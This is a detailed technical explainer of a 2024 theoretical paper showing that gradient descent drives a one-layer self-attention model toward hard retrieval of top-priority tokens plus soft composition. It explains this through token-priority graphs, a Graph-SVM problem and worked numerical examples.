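# "Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention" by Li, Huang, Ildiz, Rawat and Oymak

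## The question the paper asks and the model it studies

*Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2024), by Li, Huang and colleagues, is a theoretical paper about language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It studies what a single self-attention layer, the part of such a model that combines information from different places in the text, learns when gradient descent trains it to predict the next token. The layer learns to put all its attention on the highest-ranked tokens in its input (hard retrieval) and then mix those tokens in fixed proportions (soft composition). The ranking depends on the last token of the input and follows from a directed graph built from the training data alone.

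Yingcong Li, Yixiao Huang, M. Emrullah Ildiz and Samet Oymak worked at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, and Ankit Singh Rawat worked at Google Research in New York. They published the paper at AISTATS 2024, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics held in Valencia that May.

### From tokens to a prediction

The vocabulary has $K$ tokens. Each token $k$ has an embedding $e_k$, a vector of $d$ numbers that represents the token and stays fixed during training. A sequence of $T$ tokens becomes a matrix $X$ with one embedding per row, $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The last, $x_T$, is the query token, and the layer uses it to score every token in the sequence, including the query itself.

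The model computes attention scores with a $d \times d$ matrix $W$, its only trained parameter. Position $t$ receives the score $x_t^\top W x_T$, and the product $XWx_T$ lists all $T$ scores. In a full transformer, $W$ is the product of the key and query weight matrices, which training adjusts separately. Li and colleagues merge the two into one matrix, as most theoretical work on this model does.

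A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises $e = 2.718\ldots$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are positive and sum to one. The output of the layer is the average of the input embeddings under these weights:

$$f_W(X) = X^\top \,\mathrm{softmax}(XWx_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\, x_t .$$

If the input is *a, b, a, c*, with *c* as the query token, and $W$ gives scores of 1 to *a*, 0 to *b* and −1 to *c*, then the two positions with *a* each get an attention weight of about 0.40, *b* gets 0.15 and *c* gets 0.05. The output is roughly $0.80\,e_a + 0.15\,e_b + 0.05\,e_c$.

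To get from this vector to a prediction, the model has a prediction head: one fixed vector $c_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The score of $k$ as the next token is the inner product $c_k^\top f_W(X)$. Training compares the scores with the token that really came next, which has the index $y$, and the main theorem concerns the log-loss, $-\log\big(c_y^\top f_W(X)\big)$. It is zero when the correct token scores 1 and climbs to infinity as that score falls to 0. Gradient descent starts from some matrix $W(0)$ and repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the $n$ training sequences:

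$$W(\tau+1) = W(\tau) - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(W(\tau)).$$

Much of a working transformer is missing here. An ordinary attention layer multiplies each embedding by a value matrix before it averages; Li and colleagues set that matrix to the identity, so the layer averages the raw embeddings. They study one attention head where real layers run many side by side, and one layer where real models stack dozens, with no feed-forward network after it. There is no positional information either. An embedding identifies a token but not its place in the sequence, and one can shuffle everything before the last token without changing the output. A sequence therefore affects the prediction only through its query token and through the number of times each token occurs. If token $j$ occurs $m_j$ times and the query token is $k$, the total attention on $j$ is

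$$\frac{m_j \exp(e_j^\top W e_k)}{\sum_i m_i \exp(e_i^\top W e_k)} .$$

When $W = 0$, this is the frequency of $j$ in the input. Training can only multiply those frequencies by factors that depend on the pair $(j, k)$.

### Two assumptions that turn prediction into copying

Assumption 1 concerns the head. For every token $y$ and every other token $k$,

$$c_y^\top e_y = 1, \qquad c_y^\top e_k = 0 ,$$

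so each head vector responds to the embedding of its own token and to no other. The simplest case has embeddings of length one at right angles to each other, with $c_k = e_k$. Li and colleagues present the condition as a variation on weight tying, the common practice of using one matrix both for the embeddings and for the output scores.

The condition also limits the size of the vocabulary. Suppose some combination of embeddings, $\sum_k a_k e_k$, equals zero. Its inner product with $c_y$ is $a_y$, so every coefficient must be zero and the $K$ embeddings are linearly independent. A $d$-dimensional space contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors, so $K \le d$. The benefit of independence is that $W$ can be chosen to give the $K^2$ numbers $e_j^\top W e_k$ any values. We can therefore think of $W$ as a table with a column for each query token and, in each column, a freely adjustable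 score for each token in the vocabulary.

Under Assumption 2, the correct next token occurs somewhere in the input of every training example. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that the layer can only return an average of its input embeddings. When the embeddings are independent, that average can equal $e_y$ only if $e_y$ is among the inputs.

Together the two assumptions give the training problem a very plain form. Substitute the output into the score of the correct token:

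$$c_y^\top f_W(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\, c_y^\top x_t = \sum_{t\,:\,x_t = e_y} s_t .$$

The score of the correct token is the total attention weight on the positions where it occurs. In the example above, if *a* comes next, its score is 0.80 and the loss is $-\log 0.80 \approx 0.22$; if *b* comes next, its score is 0.15 and the loss is about 1.92. A token absent from the input scores exactly zero under every $W$, so the layer can only copy a token from its input and has to learn which one to copy.

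The same calculation explains why examples that violate Assumption 2 are useless for training. The score of the missing token is zero whatever $W$ is, so, as Li and colleagues point out, such an example has no effect on $W$. (Under log-loss, it would also make the average loss infinite, so one would have to drop it.) The scores of all $K$ tokens are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve directly as probabilities, whereas language models usually need a second softmax for this.

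Similar set-ups are still in use. In *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse one attention layer with the last token as query, at most $d$ tokens with orthogonal embeddings, and a correct token that must occur in the context. Their model does have the second softmax. They also train the prediction matrix, first on single-token inputs, and then freeze it and train $W$.

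### Implicit bias and the maximum margin

Suppose that, throughout the training data, the next token is *a* whenever the input contains *a* and ends in *c*. The loss on those examples then falls whenever the score of *a* rises relative to the other tokens' scores, but no finite $W$ makes it zero. Infinitely many matrices would drive the loss towards zero if scaled up indefinitely. They can rank tokens differently in inputs that were not in the training data, so it matters which of them gradient descent approaches. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to favour one solution among many that fit the data equally well.

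The classic case is logistic regression, which fits a weight vector $w$ to points with labels $+1$ and $-1$ and classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$. If the points lie in a plane and the line defined by $w$ separates the two labels, doubling $w$ leaves the line where it is but lowers the loss at every point, so no finite $w$ is optimal. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent the length of $w$ grows without bound while its direction converges. The limiting line is the maximum-margin separator, which stays as far as possible from the nearest points on either side.

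This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once $w$ is large, a correctly classified point contributes to the gradient with a weight of about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin, the size of $w^\top x$. A point with margin 10 has about 22,000 times the weight of a point with margin 20. The points nearest the decision boundary therefore end up determining each step and the direction of $w$.

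One can find the same direction without gradient descent by looking for the shortest $w$ that gives every point a margin of at least 1. This is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification method. *GD's Implicit Bias on Separable Data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the two agree by keeping the line horizontal and rotating and rescaling the points instead. For each rotation, it shrinks the picture until the nearest point is at distance 1 from the line. The rotation that puts the nearest point farthest from the line before shrinking allows the most shrinking, and so gives the shortest $w$.

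Convergence to this direction is slow. In the analysis of Soudry and colleagues, the loss falls like $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the error in the direction typically shrinks only like $1/\log t$. They also stress that the bias depends on the algorithm. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, may not converge to the same separator.

Real data are seldom cleanly separable, and Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, worked out how gradient descent behaves when they aren't. If the two groups on the sheet overlap, every line misclassifies some points, a longer $w$ increases the loss on those points, and there is one best $w$ of finite length. In general, a data set contains both points that a line can separate and points that conflict with one another. Gradient descent then follows a ray $\bar v + r\,\bar u$ with $r$ growing forever.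 The direction $\bar u$ is the maximum-margin separator for the separable points, chosen at right angles to the conflicting ones, and the finite offset $\bar v$ minimizes the loss on the conflicting points.

### What the 2023 papers left to prove

Two 2023 papers co-written by Yingcong Li and Samet Oymak extended these ideas to attention. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a simplified layer that sorts sequences into two classes and uses a trainable vector as its query. The layer's fixed head scores each token by how well it supports the correct label. They proved that gradient descent, from a suitable starting point, moves the query vector towards a maximum-margin solution. The margin here separates one token from the others in its sequence, rather than one class from another. Because the training problem is not convex, gradient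 descent can settle on a local solution, so the selected token need not be the highest-scoring in the sequence, as long as it scores higher than its closest rivals.

A few months later, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) extended this to self-attention with a trainable $W$ in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*. The corresponding SVM finds the smallest matrix that gives the selected token a score at least 1 higher than every other token in its sequence. If $W$ is trained as a single matrix, as Li and colleagues later chose to do, "smallest" means having the smallest sum of squared entries. If separate key and query matrices are trained instead, it means having the smallest sum of singular values, which favours matrices of low rank.

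In both papers a linear head leads attention to concentrate on one token per sequence. With a non-linear head several tokens can share the attention, and for that case *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proposed a formula much like the ray of Ji and Telgarsky:

$$W(\tau) \approx W^{\text{fin}} + \|W(\tau)\| \cdot \bar W^{\text{mm}} .$$

The growing part, along the maximum-margin direction $\bar W^{\text{mm}}$, gives all the selected tokens equal scores and every other token a lower score. The finite part $W^{\text{fin}}$ determines how attention is divided among the selected tokens. For two of them to receive attention $s_1$ and $s_2$, their scores must differ by $\log(s_1/s_2)$.

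This was a conjecture with numerical support. Tarzanagh and colleagues ran 500 random trials at each of several embedding sizes, using three sequences of four tokens. At the larger sizes, the average correlation between the formula and the trained weights was above 0.99. This excluded trials in which any attention weight fell between one in a million and one in a thousand, because it is unclear whether a token with such a weight counts as selected. They called the work an "initial approach to a complex problem" and noted that the theory still lacked, among other things, convergence rates and a full account of where gradient descent ends up from an arbitrary start. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) supplied some of what was missing for two-class problems with nearly orthogonal tokens.

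Li and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for next-token prediction. The settings differ, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The 2023 formula described the effect of a non-linear network placed after the attention layer, whereas in next-token prediction the data themselves can make several tokens share the attention, even with a linear head. Suppose the input *a, b, c* occurs four times in training, followed three times by *a* and once by *b*. The log-loss is infinite if either *a* or *b* receives no attention, and it is lowest when *a* receives three quarters of the attention, *b* one quarter and *c* none. The score of *a* must then exceed that of *b* by $\log 3$, about 1.1, while the gap between those two scores and the score of *c* must grow without limit.

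## How training data rank tokens and what attention does with the ranking

For a given query token, training keeps some score gaps between tokens finite and makes others grow without limit. Li and colleagues show that directed graphs built from the training data, called token-priority graphs, determine which gaps stay finite.

### The token-priority graph

Each query token $k$ has its own graph $\mathcal{G}^{(k)}$, whose nodes are tokens. For every training sequence that ends in $k$, the graph has an edge (an arrow) from the correct next token to each token in the input. An edge $y \to x$ means that in at least one of these sequences, the input contained both $x$ and $y$, and $y$ came next. The graph does not record how often this happened. Each query token needs its own graph because it has its own column of scores in $W$, so *a* can rank above *b* after one query token and below *b* after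 another.

Take a vocabulary of five tokens, *a, b, c, d* and *q*, whose embeddings are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles). There are five training examples, all ending in *q*:

- *a, b, q*, followed by *a* three times
- *a, b, q*, followed by *b* once
- *b, c, q*, followed by *b* once

The graph for *q* then has the edges $a \to b$, $a \to q$, $b \to a$, $b \to q$ and $b \to c$. (Each next token also gets an edge to itself, which has no effect.) Token *d* is not in the graph.

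A strongly connected component is a maximal set of nodes in which every node has a path to every other. Here *a* and *b* lead to each other, so they form one component. No edge leads from *c* or *q* to another token, so each is a component by itself. Tokens $i$ and $j$ in the same component are tied, written $i \asymp j$. If there is a path from $i$ to $j$ but not back, $i$ has strictly higher priority, written $i \Rightarrow j$.

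Li and colleagues reserve $i \Rightarrow j$ for pairs with a direct edge, while later work also accepts a longer path. This choice does not affect the scores. Tokens *a* and *c* never occur in the same input and have no edge between them, but *a* is tied with *b*, and *b* outranks *c*, so *a* must also score higher than *c*. Wu and colleagues use such chains to explain how a trained layer handles new inputs. For a fixed query token, the score gap between two tokens does not depend on the other tokens in the input. An order learned from one input therefore holds in all others, and orders learned from different inputs can be combined. The layer will pick *a* from the input *a, c, q*, which it never saw in training.

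### From a ranking to scores

Graph-SVM turns the ranking into scores by finding the smallest matrix that respects it:

$$W^{\text{svm}} = \arg\min_W \|W\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad (e_i - e_j)^\top W e_k \;
\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } i \asymp j \text{ in } \mathcal{G}^{(k)} \\ \ge 1 & \text{if } i \Rightarrow j \text{ in } \mathcal{G}^{(k)} \end{cases}$$

for every query token $k$. The expression on the left of the conditions is the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The number 1 only sets the scale.

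These conditions never contradict one another if the embeddings are linearly independent. Shrinking each component to a single node removes all cycles, so one can number the components such that each has a higher number than any component it outranks (topological sorting). Li and colleagues use these numbers as scores to prove that a solution exists. In the example, the scores could be 2 for *a* and *b* and 1 for *c* and *q*.

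But a smaller solution exists. If *a* and *b* both score $s$, then *c* and *q* can score at most $s - 1$, and with orthonormal embeddings the task is to minimize the sum of the squared scores, $2s^2 + 2(s-1)^2$. The minimum is at $s = 1/2$, so *a* and *b* score $1/2$, and *c* and *q* score $-1/2$. No condition involves *d*, so it scores 0. The columns for the other four query tokens are all zero because no training sequence ends in them.

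### The two parts of the learned matrix

Graph-SVM gives *a* and *b* equal scores even though *a* followed *a, b, q* three times as often as *b* did. A second matrix, $W^{\text{fin}}$, adds the difference in score. It belongs to the cyclic subspace, which consists of all linear combinations of the matrices $(e_i - e_j)e_k^\top$ for tokens $i$ and $j$ that are tied under query token $k$. With orthonormal embeddings, adding one of these matrices to $W$ raises the score of $i$ and lowers the score of $j$ by the same amount when the query is $k$, and changes no other score. A component of $m$ tied tokens allows $m - 1$ independent adjustments, so the example has one, between *a* and *b*.

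$W^{\text{fin}}$ is the matrix in the cyclic subspace that minimizes the log-loss after every token outside the component of the correct next token is removed from each training input. In the example, this removes *c* and *q* from the inputs, although *q* still acts as the query token. Four of the remaining examples have the input *a, b*, with next token *a* in three and *b* in one. The fifth has only *b* as input and *b* as next token. Its single token gets all the attention under any $W$, so it has no influence on $W^{\text{fin}}$. For the other four, the loss is again smallest when the score of *a* is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than that of *b*, so $W^{\text{fin}}$ adds 0.55 to the score of *a* and subtracts 0.55 from that of *b*.

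The main theorem of Li and colleagues implies that gradient descent produces the sum of the two parts,

$$W(\tau) \approx C(\tau)\, W^{\text{svm}} + W^{\text{fin}},$$

where $C(\tau)$ grows without limit as training goes on. Increasing $C$ adds the same amount to the scores of *a* and *b*, so the ratio of their attention weights stays at 3 to 1 throughout. For the two inputs in the training data, the formula gives these attention weights:

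| | *a, b, q*: *a* | *b* | *q* | *b, c, q*: *b* | *c* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C = 0$ | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| $C = 5$ | 0.748 | 0.249 | 0.003 | 0.977 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| $C \to \infty$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The term $C\,W^{\text{svm}}$ produces hard retrieval. As $C$ grows, all attention moves to the tokens of the highest-priority component in the input. The term $W^{\text{fin}}$ produces soft composition by dividing that attention among them. On *a, b, q* the output approaches $\tfrac34 e_a + \tfrac14 e_b$, and one can sample the next token in those proportions. On *b, c, q* the only token of the top component is *b*, so it receives all the attention in the limit.

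### Tokens that the data never compare

The data give only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of tokens unranked. In the example, no path connects *c* and *q* in either direction. Li and colleagues remark that any two tokens in the same graph are either ordered or tied, but the example shows that this is not true in general.

This causes no problem on the training inputs, because the correct next token has an edge to every token in its input, so its component always ranks highest. New inputs can be a problem. For example, the theorem does not determine how attention is split on the input *c, q*. The formula above would split it equally, because Graph-SVM gives both tokens the same score, but outside the cyclic subspace the theorem establishes only that $W(\tau)$ converges in direction, that is, after division by its own size. That division shrinks any fixed gap between the scores of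 *c* and *q* to zero, along with any gap that grows more slowly than $C$. The theorem is therefore consistent with both a gap of 0, which gives *c* half the attention, and a gap of 2, which gives it 88%.

In this case, the attention on the input *c, q* approaches 2/3 for *c* and 1/3 for *q*, which can be worked out from the gradient. Late in training, gradient descent lowers the score of *c* in proportion to the small amount of attention *c* still gets in *b, c, q*. It lowers the score of *q* in proportion to the attention *q* gets in all five examples. If the two scores were equal, the score of *q* would fall twice as fast. The scores fall at the same rate once *c* is ahead by $\log 2$, and the gap settles there, which gives *c* twice as much attention as *q*.

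The same can happen at the top of the ranking, where it matters more. Suppose the training data consisted of nine examples of *a, q* followed by *a* and one example of *b, q* followed by *b*. Graph-SVM would again score *a* and *b* equally, but by the same reasoning, attention on a new input *a, b, q* would approach 0.9 on *a* and 0.1 on *b*.

Token *d* never occurs with *q* in training. Its score of 0 puts it below *a* and *b* but above *c* and *q*, so on the input *d, c, q* all the attention goes to *d* in the limit. Nothing in the data supports ranking *d* above *c* and *q*. Gradient descent lowered their scores and left *d*'s where it started. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for new inputs does not cover this input, because it requires a chain from the correct token to every other token in the input.

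Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, found the same effect in a related model that also trains a feed-forward layer. They start from a partial order, in which a token is "optimal" for a query if no other token ranks above it, "non-optimal" if it ranks above no other token, and "non-comparable" if the data never rank it. Training places the non-comparable tokens in the middle, and the model attends to them when no optimal token is present. They assume that no token ranks above one token and below another, so an unseen token can only fall between two levels. With more levels, an unseen token can score higher than tokens that rank above others. For example, if four tokens form a chain of strict priorities, Graph-SVM scores them 3/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −3/2, so a token with a score of 0 goes ahead of the third even though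 the third ranks above the fourth. All of this depends on orthonormal embeddings. If the embedding of *d* resembled that of *c*, training would lower the score of *d* too.

### Repeated tokens and contradictory examples

A token's count in the input still matters after training. In the limit, each occurrence of *a* has three times the weight of each occurrence of *b*. On the input *a, b, b, b, q*, the single *a* therefore gets half the attention and the three *b*s share the other half. With a fourth *b*, the model predicts *b*. Repeating *c* makes no difference in the limit if *a* or *b* is present, because each copy of *c* has zero weight.

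At finite $C$ repetition can overturn the ranking. When $C = 5$, one *a* has as much weight as 257 copies of *c*, so it would take 258 to win. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, study a case where it takes far fewer. They rescale the trained matrix to size 1, which in the example leaves only $W^{\text{svm}}$ with $C = 1$. Now *a* has just 2.7 times the weight of *c*, and on *a, c, c, c, q* the attention on *c* is 0.45 against 0.40 for *a*. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez define a topic as a set of token-priority graphs and ask when a model trained on two topics drifts away from the topic of its input. They prove that it can do so only if some lower-priority token occurs more often than every top-priority token of that topic. (They do not count as drift the cases in which combining the topics has enlarged the top component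 itself.)

A single contrary example can enlarge a component by closing a cycle. Adding the training example *b, c, q* followed by *c* creates the edge $c \to b$, which merges *c* with *a* and *b* and leaves only *q* below them. On the input *a, c, q*, the attention on *a* then approaches 3/4 instead of 1, and the attention on *c* approaches 1/4, even though the new example does not contain *a*. Further examples can merge components but never split them, since they only add edges.

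A tie means that the gap between two tokens' scores stays finite, but the tokens can still get very unequal shares of attention. If *b* had followed the input *b, c, q* 999 times and *c* had followed it once, *c* would get 0.1% of the attention on that input. This would be hard to tell from a strict priority at any given moment in training, but under a strict priority the share of *c* would keep falling towards zero.

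Components can also form when no input has two different continuations. Suppose that *a* always follows *a, b, q*, that *b* always follows *b, c, q*, and that *c* always follows *c, a, q*, all equally often. The three tokens form a cycle. Since no set of scores can rank *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, the layer does best by scoring them equally. It then gives the correct token only half the attention on each input, even though the input fully determines the next token.

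Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also state a theorem that when two data sets are merged, a strict order in one of them may become a tie, but tokens with equal attention still have equal attention. This is true for tokens in the same component. It fails for *c* and *q*, which have equal scores only because nothing in the data separates them. If the original five examples are merged with a data set in which *c* follows *c, q*, Graph-SVM gives *c* a score of $-1/4$ and *q* a score of $-5/4$. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez repeat the remark that any two tokens in a graph are ordered or tied, but in the original examples *c* and *q* are neither.

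### In what sense the layer is an automaton

*Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Transformers*, an alternative abstract for the same work (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), calls the trained layer a "simple automaton", meaning a machine that follows fixed rules from one step to the next. At each step, the layer looks up the graph for the last token, finds the highest-priority component present in the input, samples one of its tokens in the learned proportions (adjusted for repetition), and appends it. The new token becomes the query token for the next step. For example, if the layer samples *a* after *a, b, q*, the input becomes *a, b, q, a*. No training sequence ended in *a*, so if training started from $W = 0$, all scores are zero and the layer samples from the four positions with equal probability.

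The next step depends on the last token and also on which tokens came earlier and how often. The last token is therefore unlike the current state of a finite automaton, which contains everything the automaton remembers about its past input. *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the dependence exactly. The construction starts from a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by that token's frequency in the input, then rescales the results to sum to one. For any finite $W$, and under a similar assumption about the prediction head, this reproduces the layer's output. The resulting process is no longer a Markov chain, since the frequencies depend on the whole input.

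In the limit of long training, the chain's probabilities after *q* become 3/4 for *a*, 1/4 for *b* and zero for *c*, *d* and *q*. This leaves the next token after *d, c, q* undefined, because all three tokens have probability zero. The ranking settles this case by putting *d* ahead of *c* and *q*. But the layer can only copy tokens from its input, so it will never produce *d* from *a, b, q*, no matter how long it runs.

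## Why gradient descent finds this ranking, and how fast

Hard retrieval and soft composition both depend on the claim that training takes $W$ to $C\,W^{\text{svm}} + W^{\text{fin}}$ with ever larger $C$. Li and colleagues prove it for the log-loss under Assumptions 1 and 2, from any starting matrix $W(0)$. Let $\Pi_{\text{fin}}$ be the projection onto the cyclic subspace, which keeps the part of a matrix that lies in that subspace and discards the rest. If $W^{\text{svm}} \neq 0$, then as $\tau \to \infty$

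$$\|W(\tau)\|_F \to \infty, \qquad \frac{W(\tau)}{\|W(\tau)\|_F} \to \frac{W^{\text{svm}}}{\|W^{\text{svm}}\|_F}, \qquad \Pi_{\text{fin}}(W(\tau)) \to W^{\text{fin}} .$$

The theorem needs no statistical model of the text. It holds for every finite data set that meets Assumption 2.

### Conditions and the remainder

The norm diverges only if $W^{\text{svm}} \neq 0$. The theorem as worded in the paper omits this condition, but the conference poster by Li and colleagues correctly includes it. Suppose the only training input is *a, q*, followed by *a* three times and by *q* once. The two tokens are tied, so there is nothing to rank, and from $W(0) = 0$ the scores converge to 0.55 and −0.55. Random data tend towards this case. As Li and colleagues added random examples over a fixed vocabulary, the graph eventually collapsed into a single component.

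The theorem also assumes only a constant step size, but its proof requires $\eta \le 1/L$, where $L = 2M^4\sqrt{T_{\max}}$, $M$ is the length of the longest embedding and $T_{\max}$ is the length of the longest input. Some limit is necessary, because in the *a, q* example a step size above $16/3$ makes each correction overshoot by more than the error it corrects, so the score gap does not settle at $\log 3$. The proof's limit is conservative. It is 0.29 for embeddings of length one and inputs of three tokens.

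The "≈" in $W(\tau) \approx C(\tau)\,W^{\text{svm}} + W^{\text{fin}}$ leaves out a remainder, which only has to grow more slowly than $C(\tau)$. This remainder includes the gap of $\log 2$ between *c* and *q* in the previous section's five-example data set, and any part of $W(0)$ that training doesn't change. For example, with orthonormal embeddings, a random starting score for *d* would never change.

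A similar split occurs without attention. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) studied models that predict the next token from a fixed vector for each context. In one subspace, gradient descent matches the score differences between the tokens that followed a context to their log-odds. In the orthogonal subspace, the weights grow without limit in a maximum-margin direction. Each context in these linear models has its own set of possible next tokens, whereas all inputs to the attention layer that end in the same token share one set of scores, which is why the attention layer's split follows the components of a graph.

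### The proof

Consider a training example with query token $k$ and correct next token $y$, in which token $j$ occurs $m_j$ times. Write $z_j = e_j^\top W e_k$ for the score of $j$. The loss on this example is

$$\log \sum_j m_j e^{z_j} \;-\; z_y \;-\; \log m_y .$$

The first term, a log-sum-exp, is a convex function of the scores. The second is linear, the third is constant, and the scores are linear in $W$. The training loss is therefore convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Convexity here depends on both the head and the loss, because Assumption 1 makes the score of the correct token a sum of attention weights, and the logarithm cancels the exponential in the softmax. With other heads or losses, convexity can fail and training may converge to a different solution.

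Moving $W$ in some direction changes the scores of the tokens in the input, and the second derivative of the loss in that direction is the variance of those changes under the current attention weights. It is zero only if all the scores change equally. No nonzero direction in the cyclic subspace changes the scores equally for every training input, so the loss is strictly convex there.

Next comes the gradient. Writing $\bar x_i$ for the query embedding of example $i$ and $s_{it}$ for its attention weights,

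$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{t\,:\,x_{it}\neq e_{y_i}} s_{it}\,(x_{it} - e_{y_i})\,\bar x_i^\top .$$

Each step lowers the score of every wrong token and raises that of the correct token, in proportion to the attention the wrong token gets. In the inner product of this gradient with $W^{\text{svm}}$, every wrong token contributes minus its attention weight times the gap that Graph-SVM puts between it and the correct token. That gap is 0 for a tied token and at least 1 for a lower-priority one. Softmax gives every token some attention, so the inner product is negative whenever there are lower-priority tokens. In the five-example data set, it equals −0.4 at $W = 0$.

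It follows that the gradient is not zero at any finite $W$. With a small step size, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_F^2$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the gradient must shrink towards zero, which is possible only if $\|W\|_F$ tends to infinity.

The cyclic part of $W$, however, stays finite, because a large gap between two tied tokens would make the loss on some example large. If each token occurs once in an input, the loss is at least the score of any token there minus the score of the correct one. In the five-example data set, the total loss starts at $5\log 3 \approx 5.5$ when $W(0) = 0$ and never rises. In one example *b* is correct and *a* is in the input, and in three others the roles are reversed, so neither token's score can exceed the other's by more than 5.5. In a longer cycle, each edge limits how far a wrong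 token's score can exceed the correct one's, and adding these limits around the cycle bounds every gap in both directions.

Li and colleagues argue that the loss on the reduced data, from which they have removed all lower-priority tokens, goes to infinity along any ray in the cyclic subspace. Since this loss is also strictly convex there, it has exactly one minimum, $W^{\text{fin}}$. The full loss is never below the loss on the reduced data but falls towards the same minimum value, which forces the cyclic part of $W(\tau)$ towards $W^{\text{fin}}$. In the five-example data set, the average loss falls from 1.10 towards 0.45. The remaining 0.45 is unavoidable because either *a* or *b* can follow *a, b, q*.

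Strong connectivity plays the same role in the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The model gives each competitor a score, and the log-odds that one beats another equal the difference between their scores. A competitor that has won all its matches has no finite best-fitting score. The estimates are all finite exactly when the graph of who beat whom is strongly connected. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) states this condition equivalently as the requirement that, however one splits the competitors into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first. Hunter (2004), in *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models*, gave algorithms for fitting such models and simple conditions under which they converge to the unique estimate. A training example for the attention layer is like a contest that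 the correct token wins against all the other tokens in the input.

The excess loss shrinks fastest when $W$ grows along $W^{\text{svm}}$. Suppose the part of $W$ outside the cyclic subspace has size $R$. If it points along $W^{\text{svm}}$, every strict priority has a score gap of at least $R/\|W^{\text{svm}}\|_F$, and the loss exceeds its lower limit by at most a constant times $e^{-R/\|W^{\text{svm}}\|_F}$. Since $W^{\text{svm}}$ is the smallest matrix with gaps of 1, any other direction makes at least one gap smaller by a fixed fraction, so its excess loss is exponentially larger once $R$ is large. In the five-example data set, $W^{\text{svm}}$ has size 1. The scores from topological sorting (2 for *a* and *b*, 1 for *c* and *q*) respect the same ranking, but their matrix has size $\sqrt{10}$. When both matrices are scaled to size 20, the gaps are 20 for $W^{\text{svm}}$ and 6.3 for the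 other. A lower-priority token then has $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of a top token's weight with $W^{\text{svm}}$ and 0.002 with the other.

This shows that $W^{\text{svm}}$ is the best direction, and the proof must still show that gradient descent takes it. It compares $W(\tau)$ with a matrix that has the same cyclic part, and whose other part points along $W^{\text{svm}}$ and is longer by a factor of $1 + \pi$, where $\pi$ is small. For large enough $R$ this matrix has the lower loss, so by convexity the downhill direction at $W(\tau)$ points partly towards it. Summing over all later steps shows that the cosine of the angle between $W(\tau)$ and $W^{\text{svm}}$ is at least $1/(1+\pi)$ in the limit. Since $\pi$ can be arbitrarily small, the cosine tends to 1. The required size $R$ grows like $1/\pi$, which suggests that convergence may be slow.

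### Other losses and heads

Some of these results hold without convexity if we replace gradient descent with the regularization path, an idealised procedure that finds the lowest-loss matrix of size at most $R$ and then lets $R$ grow. Under Assumptions 1 and 2, Theorem 3 of Li and colleagues gives the same limits for any strictly decreasing loss with a bounded slope, except that several matrices may now qualify as $W^{\text{fin}}$. Their proof also assumes that the slope is bounded away from zero, which excludes the squared loss $(1-u)^2$ because it flattens as the correct token's score $u$ approaches 1.

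Theorem 4 covers acyclic data, where no graph has a cycle, so there is nothing to compose. It loosens the condition on the head. $c_y$ must still score the embedding of $y$ higher than any other embedding, but the others need not score zero. The direction still tends to $W^{\text{svm}}$ if Graph-SVM has a solution. The theorem has to assume a solution exists because the vocabulary may now be larger than the embedding dimension. Neither theorem shows that an actual training method finds the best matrix of each size.

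### The experiments

Li and colleagues checked the main theorem on synthetic data, averaging each result over 100 random instances. They drew embeddings at random from the unit sphere and filled the inputs with random tokens. In the general case, they picked the correct next token at random from the input; for acyclic data, they took the input token highest in a priority order. To find $W^{\text{fin}}$, they trained a separate model on the reduced data. Training took 4,000 steps in the two smaller experiments. "Correlation" below means the cosine between $W(\tau)$ and $W^{\text{svm}}$ at the end of training.

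| Data | Vocabulary $K$ | Dimension $d$ | Sequences $n$ | Length $T$ | Correlation | Distance to $W^{\text{fin}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.987 | below 0.01 |
| Acyclic | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 | above 0.99 | none to measure |
| Large vocabulary | 10,000 | 128 | 16 | 64 | 0.987 | 0.025 |

The figures agree with the theorem, but the experiments use a different training method, normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its norm so that every step has length $\eta$. Plain gradient descent slows down as the gradient shrinks, so it would take far longer to saturate the softmax.

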